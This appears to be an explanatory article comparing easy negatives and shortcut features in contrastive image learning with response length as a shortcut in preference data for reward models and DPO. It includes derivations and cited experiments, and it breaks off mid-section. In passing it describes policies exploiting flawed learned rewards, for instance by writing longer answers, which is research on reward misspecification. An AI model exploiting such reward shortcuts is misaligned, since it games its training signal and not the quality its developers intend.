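# Shortcut features learned from easy negatives, and response length as their counterpart in preference data

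## Learning from pairs, and what makes a pair easy

Many machine-learning systems learn from comparisons. An image model learns whether two pictures belong together, and a language model learns which of two responses people prefer. In both cases, developers have to decide how different the two sides of a comparison should be. Very different sides are easy to produce and quick to learn from, but they also give a model many ways to tell them apart, some of which have nothing to do with the task.

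A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Suppose the prompt asks why the Moon has phases. The chosen response uses 150 words and four bullet points to explain that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, the Moon circles the Earth about once a month, the lit half therefore faces the Earth at a changing angle, and the Earth's shadow matters only in eclipses. The rejected response is a single sentence, "The Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon." The label is right, but a model could fit it by learning to prefer correct astronomy, long answers, or bullet points. Even after training on a thousand more pairs built the same way, we could not tell from the pairs which preference the model had learned.

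Real datasets contain similar cases. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* The prompt is a question about whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same, to be answered with 0 or 1. The chosen response is a 0 followed by two sentences of explanation, and the rejected response is only "1". An automatic scorer gave the chosen response 10.3 and the rejected one 3.4, a wide margin, although the prompt called for nothing beyond the digit.

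### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector. Each training example has an anchor, the item that the encoder is processing, along with a positive that should match it and negatives that should not. With photographs, the anchor and the positive are often two random crops of the same picture, and the negatives are crops of other pictures, so the photographs need no labels. A similarity score $s$ measures how well two items match, usually as the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

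The standard loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* and which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes as widely used. For an anchor $x$, a positive $x^+$ and $m$ negatives $x_i^-$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s(x,x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

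The numerator grows with the score of the positive, and the denominator sums the same quantity over the positive and all the negatives. The fraction is therefore the probability that the model assigns to the right answer in a multiple-choice question with $m+1$ options, and the loss falls as that probability approaches 1. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the best possible score reflects how likely a candidate is to appear with this anchor, divided by how likely it is to appear among the negatives. The source of the negatives therefore affects what the encoder has to represent.

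The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the loss concentrates on the most similar candidates. Suppose one negative has a similarity of 0.7 to the anchor and another has 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the loss weights the first about 1.8 times as heavily as the second. At a temperature of 0.1, it weights the first about 400 times as heavily.

An easy negative is one that the model already distinguishes easily from the anchor, and a hard negative is one that it still confuses with the anchor. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) use essentially this definition in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*. In *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) measured hardness by the negative's current similarity score with the anchor, so the same picture can be hard for one anchor and easy for another, and can change from hard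 to easy during training.

They then trained image encoders on selected slices of the negatives and tested how well a simple classifier could recognise objects from the resulting vectors. Training on only the hardest 5% came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy reached with all the negatives, while training on the easiest 95% fell about 5 points short. Removing the hardest 0.1% did no harm and sometimes helped, because many of those negatives showed the same kind of object as the anchor, which made them more like labelling errors than useful hard cases.

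An older result on speech gives an idea of how much easy negatives can hurt what an encoder learns. Van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder to pick out the true continuation of a recording from a set of negatives, then tested whether a linear classifier could identify individual speech sounds from its vectors. The classifier got 57.3% right when the negatives came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. This is probably because the encoder can rule out most mixed-speaker negatives by voice alone, so it has less need to represent what the speaker said. Adding negatives from the anchor's own recording to the mixed-speaker set also raised accuracy to 64.6%, so including some hard negatives among the easy ones was enough to match the same-speaker result.

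### Shortcut features

Voice in that experiment behaves like a shortcut feature, a property that separates the training pairs but is not what the task is meant to measure. The idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a small network that learned to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape.

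A test set drawn from the same source as the training data could not have exposed the problem, because both rules give the right answers there. Similarly, if chosen responses are longer in both the training and held-out preference pairs, high accuracy on the held-out pairs is no evidence that a model judges quality.

The classic shortcut in contrastive learning is colour. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colour histograms, while crops of different photographs usually do not, so an encoder can match crops by colour and learn little about the objects in them. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) call this feature suppression, where the encoder uses some of the features that would help with the task and ignores the rest. Their account of hard examples fits the speech result well. An example is hard when the encoder's current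 features do not separate it, so hard examples can push the encoder to learn new ones.

### Reward models, policies and DPO

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers usually make one by adding a small output layer to a language model. Annotators do not need to supply the scores themselves. They only choose between responses, and the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents as a simple and widely used choice, connects the two. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, given prompt $x$, to $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

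$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the score difference as the log odds that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. A difference of 2 therefore corresponds to a probability of about 88%. InfoNCE with a single negative has the same logistic form.

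The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so whatever adds the same amount to both cancels out, and anything that differs between the responses can serve as evidence. A pair also contributes little once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin, because its gradient is scaled by $\sigma(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w))$, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and below 0.02 when the chosen response leads by 4. A model that reaches that lead by counting words gets almost no further correction from the pair.

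The reward model then trains a policy, the language model that writes the responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, usually the policy's starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty does not correct the reward, so if extra length raises the score, the policy can benefit from writing more until the penalty outweighs the gain.

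Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, drops the separate reward model. They show that the best policy under the objective above determines the reward: it equals $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{ref}(y|x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves a loss on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

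In effect, the policy acts as its own reward model. It trains on the same pairs, so it can learn a shortcut directly from them, without a separate reward model where developers might have looked for the shortcut.

### Three meanings of "easy"

"Easy" has a fairly settled meaning in contrastive learning, but in work on preference data it can mean a large quality gap, a large surface distance, or high model confidence.

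The quality gap is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one by the standard that matters. Human annotators can grade it directly, as they did for *Llama 2* (2023) on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". More often, developers take the difference between two scores from an existing reward model, which Huang and colleagues call the explicit reward margin. This margin is only an estimate of the gap. In another of their examples, the model is asked what Zulu soldiers are called and told to reply "No answer" if the text doesn't include the name. The text doesn't include it, but the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points higher than the correct "No answer".

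Surface distance is how much two responses differ in wording, length and layout, regardless of quality. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured it for several ways of building pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. When GPT-4 Turbo lightly revised a smaller model's response, on average 43% of the distinct tokens in the two versions appeared in both. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote a fresh response, the overlap fell to 24%, and the average number of single-character edits needed to turn one response into the other rose from 1,108 to 1,607. Both methods use the stronger model's text as the chosen response, but fresh responses introduce many more differences, some of which are unrelated to why one response is better.

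Confidence is how strongly the model being trained already favours the chosen response. It comes closest to the contrastive sense of "easy", because it depends on the model and changes during training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured it for reward models as the difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses, averaged over every pass through the data after the first. For a policy, the counterpart is the implicit reward margin, which is the difference between the rewards that the policy implies for the two responses.

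Estimated quality gap and confidence often disagree. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, plotted one against the other on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and found only a weak correlation. On some pairs, the policy strongly favoured the chosen response while an outside reward model scored the rejected one much higher. Huang and colleagues point out that some earlier work recommended selecting pairs with large explicit margins, while other earlier work recommended small implicit margins. These two rules can conflict. For example, both margins are large for the Tabasco pair, so the first rule keeps it and the second discards it.

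A few invented pairs show how far the three senses can separate. The last column is a guess about a typical model.

| Chosen and rejected response | Quality gap | Surface distance | Likely confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$; the same proof with $2n+2$ where $2n+1$ belongs | Large: the second proof fails | One digit | Low, unless the model follows the algebra |
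| "The capital of Australia is Canberra"; the same sentence with "Sydney" | Large | One word | High: the model probably knows the fact already |
| Instructions for boiling an egg as a numbered list; the same steps as a paragraph | Close to none | Large | High, if lists won most earlier pairs |
| The two answers about the Moon | Large | Large | High, for any of several reasons |

### The hypothesis

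Developers often deliberately widen the quality gap between the two responses in a pair. One common method is to sample five responses to a prompt from one model, score them with a reward model, and keep the highest and the lowest, as Huang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues did in some of their experiments. Another is to ask a model for a good response and then, with a different instruction, for an unhelpful one; Singhal and colleagues studied a dataset built this way. Developers can also pair a strong model's response with a weak model's. The theory in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) supports the practice up to a point, because picking the best of more samples widens every margin in the reward that the data implies, which makes that reward easier to learn.

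The hypothesis is that these wide-gap pairs act as easy negatives. The prompt corresponds to the anchor, the chosen response to the positive and the rejected response to the negative. Length, formatting or the habits of the model that wrote the response correspond to colour. If the parallel holds, a reward model trained on such pairs can tell chosen responses from rejected ones without learning much about quality, and a policy trained on that reward will shift towards whatever cue the reward model used.

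This happens only if the wide quality gap comes with a surface difference and the model relies on that difference instead of quality. Neither is guaranteed. The Canberra pair has a wide gap and almost no surface difference. The best and worst of five samples from one model may not differ in house style, although they could still differ in length. Deng and colleagues argue that wide gaps also have an advantage, because scoring errors are less likely to flip the label, whereas near-ties can be mislabelled, much as the very hardest image negatives can. Length is also a less clear-cut shortcut than colour, because the extra content in a longer answer sometimes makes it better.

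The hypothesis can be tested. If it is right, a reward model trained only on wide-gap pairs should judge new pairs of the same kind accurately and do poorly on pairs like the two proofs, where the responses look alike but one is wrong. Training on pairs that differ less on the surface should reduce this difference in accuracy, provided their labels are equally reliable.

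## What the theory says: why a pairwise loss permits shortcuts

With a single negative, the loss that trains an encoder to match photographs is the same function as the loss that trains a reward model to rank answers. The shape of that function explains why a model that has found a shortcut, such as matching photographs by colour or ranking answers by length, gets little further correction. However, one of the main theorems about contrastive learning does not hold for a simple reward model, which affects which preference pairs developers should collect.

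### The same loss in both fields

Take InfoNCE with one negative, and write $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the anchor's similarity to the positive and to the negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the positive's term gives

$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s^+ - s^-)/\tau}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{s^+ - s^-}{\tau}\right)$$

If we read $s/\tau$ as the score of a response, the right-hand side is the Bradley-Terry loss. *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora et al., 2019) treats the contrastive loss as a logistic loss on a difference of similarities. *Self-supervised Contrastive Learning for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (2024) points out the same identity for a ranking loss common in recommender systems.

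*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024) compares the contrastive loss with one negative to the DPO loss and finds that they differ mainly in what counts as a negative. Its method distorts an image and uses the model's answer about the distorted copy as the rejected response, whereas contrastive learning would treat the distorted copy as a positive.

The two losses also share a statistical interpretation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry model as giving each item a hidden strength that observed preferences reflect with some noise. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* interprets InfoNCE similarly. Each candidate has a utility equal to its score plus random noise, and training adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as likely as possible. In both cases the data record only which candidate won, not why, so any score that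 predicts the winners will fit.

### How a shortcut weakens the gradient

From here on, let $m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ be the margin, the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and let $N$ be the number of negatives. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to the margin is $-(1-\sigma(m)) = -\sigma(-m)$. By the chain rule, the gradient for any parameter $\theta$ of the model is

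$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = -\sigma(-m)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the scaling described earlier. It applies to the whole pair, wherever the margin comes from.

| Margin $m$ | Loss | Gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

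Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in every pair, and the model has learned to give it a margin of 3 on length alone. The weight on each pair has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.047, so anything else the model could learn from the pair, including what makes the chosen response better, has less than a tenth of its original influence. The model can still learn about quality, because the loss is not zero at any finite margin, but it learns slowly.

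*Gradient Starvation* (2020) takes its title from an existing name for this effect and proves a version of it for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, which for two classes is the same logistic function as the pairwise loss. In one demonstration, a small network had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When a straight line could separate the groups by a narrow margin, the network relied on horizontal position and ignored vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that no straight line could separate them, the network used both.

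The theorem applies to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models, trained with a penalty on large weights. It covers two features of unequal strength whose effects on the training examples overlap. Under those conditions, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. According to the paper, this can be useful when new data share the dominant feature, because the network is less likely to overfit to minor ones. For a reward model, that benefit would last only while longer answers remained better.

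*Zero-Flow Encoders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shortcut can keep a contrastive encoder from learning features useful for recognizing objects. The researchers added a random patch to the corner of each training image, so that two views of one image shared a patch and views of different images did not. In a test on small images, the loss of SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, soon fell close to zero. On STL-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object, a linear classifier using vectors from the encoder trained on patched images was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing. The same method trained on clean images reached about 70%. A model that learned by filling in hidden parts of the patched images reached 56%, about the same as on clean ones, so the objects could still be learned despite the patch. The patch is an extreme case because it identifies every image perfectly,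 and length doesn't predict preference labels nearly that well.

Besides the weight $\sigma(-m)$, the gradient has a second factor, $\partial m/\partial\theta$, which measures how much a change in the parameters would move the two scores apart. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) shows that this factor tends to grow with the distance between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. For the final scoring layer, the size of the update is exactly $\sigma(-m)$ times that distance. For example, a pair that the model ranks wrongly, with a margin of −1 and a distance of 1, produces an update of 0.73. A pair that it already ranks correctly, with a margin of 1 and a distance of 5, produces a larger update of 1.34, even though it needs less correction.

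Xie and colleagues found the smallest distances and the weakest updates among reasoning pairs, where a correct solution often differs from a wrong one by a single mistake. When they rescaled each pair's loss to offset the distance, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in four comparisons, while average accuracy across all categories rose by 1 to 2. This supports the idea that pairs with very different responses reduce how much a model learns from pairs with subtle differences. However, the distance they used is between a model's representations of the responses, which is related to, but not the same as, the surface distance between the responses.

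DPO shows a similar bias towards whatever is easiest to tell apart. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, trained Llama 2 to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements that did or did not fit a given persona. The training loss fell faster for personas whose fitting and non-fitting statements were further apart in the model's representations. When they trained two personas together, the one with higher priority under their theory improved faster.

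They also derive the first training step for a mixture of behaviours. If $b_i$ is the difference between the average representations of the two kinds of statement for behaviour $i$, the step is proportional to the average of all the $b_i$. If two unrelated behaviours have differences of length 3 and 1, this step helps the behaviour with the larger difference nine times as much as the other, because that behaviour both contributes more to the step and gains more from it. The differences in this experiment were between prompts, and the responses were always "Yes" and "No", so the experiment supports the general mechanism but doesn't test differences between responses.

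### Two theorems about suppressed features

Robinson and colleagues prove that even perfect training with InfoNCE does not guarantee that an encoder learns the right features, so more training may not make up for a weak gradient. They assume that every image comes from a set of independent features, such as colour and shape, and that no two images look identical. The encoder maps each image to a point on a sphere.

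By their definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, so nobody could infer the value from the output. It distinguishes the feature if different values always map to non-overlapping regions of the sphere. Many encoders neither suppress nor distinguish a given feature.

For any feature, there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible loss (Proposition 1). The proof assumes that each feature is uniformly distributed on a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output, that the number of negatives goes to infinity, and that the encoder can be essentially any function.

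An example with pictures of a single arrow shows why this holds. The arrow can point in any direction and have any hue on a colour wheel, with all combinations equally likely, and the encoder maps each picture to a point on a circle. With infinitely many negatives, the loss splits into two terms. The first is lowest when two views of one picture land on the same point, and the second is lowest when the pictures as a whole spread evenly around the circle. An encoder that outputs the hue minimises both terms, and so does one that outputs the direction. The two encoders therefore have the same loss, although the hue encoder is useless for finding arrows that point left.

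Proposition 2 covers training examples in which the anchor, the positive and all the negatives always share certain features, though those features can vary from one example to the next. Under the same assumptions about how the features are distributed, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses the shared features. If blue arrows are compared only with blue arrows, and red with red, hue no longer helps to pick out the positive, so the best encoder uses direction and its output contains no information about hue.

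This is the theoretical case for hard negatives, but it also shows that an encoder trained only on negatives that match the anchor on the shortcut feature loses that feature. Robinson and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments.

Proposition 1 shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) study that question for linear encoders and a related contrastive loss in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*. When the encoder has too few output dimensions for all the features, some lowest-loss solutions keep the feature that identifies the class of object. But the one with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most between examples, and drops the class feature if it isn't among them. Adding dimensions solves that problem, but a second theorem shows that the class feature can still disappear if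 the random changes used to create positives disturb it and leave a rich set of irrelevant features intact.

In simulations by Xue and colleagues, gradient descent behaved as the smallest-weights solution predicts. They acknowledge that researchers still debate whether gradient descent tends toward that solution in general.

### A linear reward that confuses quality with length

A reward model produces one number and has no sphere to fill, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. A much simpler model shows that the same ambiguity can arise. The linear model and the calculations based on it, through the end of this section, come from no published paper. They are derived here from the Bradley-Terry loss. Let the reward be

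$$r = a \cdot \text{quality} + b \cdot \text{length}$$

with both properties measured in convenient units. If the chosen response exceeds the rejected one by $\Delta q$ in quality and $\Delta\ell$ in length, the margin is $a\Delta q + b\Delta\ell$.

Now suppose that both differences are 1 in every training pair. The margin is always $a + b$, so the loss depends only on that sum. All combinations with $a + b = 3$ fit equally well, including a model that uses only quality, $(a,b) = (3,0)$, and one that relies mostly on length, $(1,2)$. Both rank every training pair correctly, along with every held-out pair of the same kind. A larger dataset doesn't help, because each new pair also constrains only the sum.

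They disagree once the correlation breaks. Take a new pair in which the better response is better by 1 but shorter by 2:

- With $(3,0)$, the margin is $3 \times 1 + 0 \times (-2) = 3$, and the model gives the better response a 95% chance of being preferred.
- With $(1,2)$, the margin is $1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-2) = -3$, and that chance falls to 5%.

When $a + b = 3$, the model gets this pair wrong if $b$ is above 1. A policy trained on the second reward would also gain as much from one extra unit of length as from two of quality.

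The training method determines which combination the model reaches. Gradient descent from zero increases $a$ and $b$ equally and arrives at $(1.5, 1.5)$, which already gets the new pair wrong. But a network may represent length more strongly than quality. If its internal signal for length is $\sqrt{2}$ times as strong, the weight on that signal grows $\sqrt{2}$ times as fast and multiplies a signal $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so $b$ grows twice as fast as $a$ and the model arrives at $(1,2)$. Length is easier to represent than quality, so the real difference could be much larger.

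Research on simulated robots has found similar failures. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models did well on held-out pairs, but policies trained with those models performed poorly. The models even gave higher rewards to these poor policies than to an expert policy. More data did not fix the problem on three of the tasks. On a simpler task, the learned reward was clearly wrong only with the smallest dataset.

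*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) similarly reports that two standard methods improved only slightly with more comparisons, then levelled off. It attributes this to the extra comparisons reinforcing the models' reliance on spurious features. The linear model would predict this reinforcement if the new comparisons repeated the old correlation.

### Matching lengths is different from varying them

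Proposition 2 suggests an obvious remedy. If holding a feature constant makes an encoder suppress it, pairs of equal length should teach a reward model to ignore length. In the linear model they don't. The gradient for the length coefficient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = -\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\ell$$

When the two responses have the same length, $\Delta\ell$ is zero, and so is the gradient with respect to $b$. If the model starts at $(a, b) = (1, 2)$, training on length-matched pairs raises $a$ and leaves $b$ at 2. Once $a$ passes 4, the model ranks the earlier difficult pair correctly, but a policy would still earn 2 points of reward for each extra unit of length.

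The two cases differ because the output vectors of Robinson and colleagues' encoder all have length 1, so encoding one feature more strongly leaves less room for the others. Suppose a fraction $h$ of each vector's squared length encodes hue and the rest encodes direction. If all the candidates share the anchor's hue, the hue part adds $h$ to every similarity and cancels out of every comparison, while the differences due to direction are multiplied by $1-h$. Encoding hue therefore makes the loss worse, and the best encoder does not encode it. A reward model has no such constraint, so a preference for response length cancels out of a length-matched pair without shrinking the score difference due to quality.

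Length-matched pairs can still help if they are in the data from the start. Suppose the better response is also longer in half of the pairs, and the responses are equally long in the other half. Starting from zero, $a$ grows at least twice as fast as $b$, because every pair raises $a$ and only half of them raise $b$. The model ranks the difficult pair correctly throughout. It learns a weaker preference for length than it otherwise would, but no pair lowers $b$. A penalty on large weights would shrink $b$ slowly. In a real network, quality and length share parameters, so updates aimed at one could change the other in either direction.

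Pairs with varied lengths do push $b$ down. Suppose the chosen response is always better by 1, but is longer by 1 in half of the pairs and shorter by 1 in the other half. At $(1,2)$, the pairs with a longer chosen response have a margin of 3 and push $b$ up with a weight of 0.047. The pairs with a shorter chosen response have a margin of −1 and push $b$ down with a weight of 0.731. The net push is downward until $b$ reaches zero, where the two balance. To teach a model to ignore length, the chosen response should therefore be shorter about as often as it is longer, whatever the size of the quality gap.

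*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses causal inference to describe a similar requirement, latent positivity: every combination of the underlying factors must be able to appear in the data. In its experiments, when some combinations were scarce in the training data, Bradley-Terry models became much less accurate on examples that broke the correlation they were trained on. No combination was completely missing, so unlimited data would in principle have been enough. In a limited dataset, a few short but good responses may not outweigh many long ones.

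Ties also supply the missing information. If annotators judge two responses equally good and one is longer by 1, a loss with a target preference of 50% has a gradient of $\sigma(b) - 0.5$ with respect to $b$. At $b = 2$ this is 0.38, so gradient descent again lowers $b$. Ties can differ in how much they change a model's reliance on a spurious feature, so *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses this kind of influence to choose which ties to train on.

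### What else separates preference pairs from negatives

Contrastive labels come from sampling, so two crops of one photograph are a positive pair by construction. Preference labels come from the judgement of annotators, who may themselves like longer answers. Suppose their choices follow $\sigma(\Delta q + 0.5\Delta\ell)$. A reward model trained on plenty of pairs with varied lengths will then correctly learn a length coefficient of 0.5. Varying the lengths removes only the correlation that the choice of pairs introduced, so the annotators' own preference for length remains.

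The quality gap also affects how reliable the labels are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators will choose the worse response 38% of the time if the true rewards differ by 0.5, and 5% of the time if they differ by 3. Replacing wide-gap pairs with close ones therefore leaves less room for shortcuts but adds label errors.

Contrastive learning also has label errors, which Arora and colleagues call class collisions, where a negative belongs to the same class as the anchor. With ten equally common classes and random sampling, this happens to one negative in ten. These errors come from sampling, while those in preference data come from human uncertainty. The earlier finding that the hardest image negatives often show the same kind of object as the anchor suggests that difficult examples are more likely to be mislabeled in both fields.

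The number of negatives also matters. A preference pair has one rejected response, while contrastive training often compares an anchor with hundreds of negatives. If $N$ negatives all trail the positive by a margin of 3, the gradient weight on the positive is $Ne^{-3}/(1+Ne^{-3})$, which is 0.047 for one negative and 0.93 for 255. A margin that leaves little gradient in a preference pair can therefore still leave a large gradient in a contrastive batch. A large batch will also contain some hard negatives by chance. If one image in ten shares the anchor's colour, 50 random negatives will include at least one such image more than 99% of the time. For both reasons, preference pairs leave more room for shortcuts than the comparison with image encoders would suggest.

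Finally, the best contrastive score always depends on where the negatives come from. A reward model can avoid this dependence if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the pairs cover enough combinations of quality and length, because the same reward then fits best however developers choose the pairs. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no single score can reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which model's responses the annotators compared. Human preferences probably don't fit a single score perfectly, so the choice of pairs is likely to affect the learned reward even with unlimited data.

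## Controlled experiments on images with known features

The theorems about suppressed features don't establish how often ordinary training produces an encoder that ignores an informative feature. This is hard to test with photographs, because nobody can list all the features of a photograph and many of them occur together. Boats usually appear on water, for example, so an encoder that seems to recognise boats may only recognise water. Researchers who build their own images know every feature and can make the features independent.

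Hermann and Lampinen introduced the Trifeature dataset in 2020. Each image shows one shape with one texture in one colour, and each of these features has ten possible values. All 1,000 combinations are equally common, so knowing the colour doesn't help predict the shape. *SynCo* (2026) uses pairs of these images, with 800 of the combinations for training and the other 200 for evaluation.

As in the earlier experiments, researchers use a linear classifier to test what the encoder has learned, here one feature at a time. They can compare the score with the one for a network with random weights, which already preserves some simple features. A low score means that a linear classifier cannot recover the feature, although the vectors may still contain it in a nonlinear form. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* and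 define suppression by what a linear classifier can recover. They still treat suppression as a problem for SimCLR, and propose a different loss that did better in simulations and in diagnosing a type of leukaemia from images of blood cells.

### How little it takes to suppress a feature

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets in which two features compete and controlled the strength of one. Each image in one dataset has two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. The first digit is always 20 pixels wide, while the second ranges from 20 to 80. They trained one network with SimCLR and another with ordinary labels, using the same random crops, and tested how well a linear classifier could identify each digit.

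This is how often it read the small digit correctly:

| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Trained with labels | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% | 16.5% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% | 16.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, accuracy on the small digit fell almost to the level of an untrained network, while accuracy on the large digit stayed near 99%. The network trained with labels could still identify the small digit, so the contrastive task must be responsible. Crowding doesn't explain the drop either, because SimCLR's accuracy stayed at about 99% with eight digits of equal size on the canvas. The lower temperature delayed the drop, probably because it gives more weight to negatives whose large digits look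 like the anchor's.

Chen and colleagues built a second dataset, in which the strength of a shortcut can be measured in bits. They gave each image extra channels, alongside red, green and blue, that held a random integer in binary. The random changes that turn one image into two views did not alter these channels, so both views carried the same integer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely.

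So few bits are enough because even 15 bits can take 32,768 values. In a batch of 1,024 images, about 97% will have an integer that no other image shares, and the encoder can identify the positive from the integer alone. A larger batch contains more images with matching integers, but each extra bit doubles the batch size needed to keep matches equally common. Chen and colleagues estimate that countering 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images.

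Changing the contrastive loss did not solve the problem. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, lost much less accuracy. Similarly, the model that filled in hidden parts of images handled the corner patches described earlier.

The researchers acknowledge that random integers are an artificial shortcut. Their third dataset is closer to real photographs. They overlaid nine copies of a handwritten digit on each picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and varied how many different handwritten digits they used. As that number grew, the digit identified the photograph better, and the encoder's vectors became better for recognising digits but much worse for recognising objects. A network trained with object labels was almost unaffected.

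### Harder comparisons change which features an encoder learns

Robinson and colleagues tested whether the difficulty of the comparisons determines which feature an encoder suppresses. They used SimCLR to train 33 encoders on Trifeature, all with ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. They varied the temperature and how strongly the training favoured hard negatives. They left out SimCLR's usual random colour changes, which would have corrupted the colour feature. They trained another 7 encoders on STL-digits, which consists of STL-10 photographs with nine copies of a handwritten digit on each.

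When the comparisons were easy, with a high temperature or little emphasis on hard negatives, the encoders represented colour well and shape and texture poorly. Harder comparisons improved shape and texture but worsened colour. On STL-digits, easy comparisons similarly favoured digits and harder ones favoured objects. At the easiest settings, a linear classifier recognised objects less well from the trained encoder's features than from those of the untrained encoder.

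Colour had an advantage before training, because a classifier can easily read it even from a network with random weights. The reversal is therefore good evidence for the earlier account of hard examples. It is also consistent with the theorem that an encoder loses a feature that all the candidates share.

Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to make fewer errors on colour and digits but more on shape, texture and objects. A developer who picked the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore tend to pick one that had learned the shortcut. This correlation is limited further evidence, because the 33 Trifeature encoders are the same ones that revealed the trade-off. Robinson and colleagues also calculated every loss at a temperature of 0.5, whatever temperature the encoder had trained with, which probably favours encoders trained on easier comparisons. The correlation doesn't show that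 training a given encoder for longer makes it worse at recognising shapes.

### Which negatives matter in ordinary photographs

Cai and colleagues found that the hardest 5% of negatives are nearly sufficient, and the easiest 95% are not. They used MoCo v2, a contrastive method that keeps a long queue of earlier images as negatives, on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whose features nobody controls.

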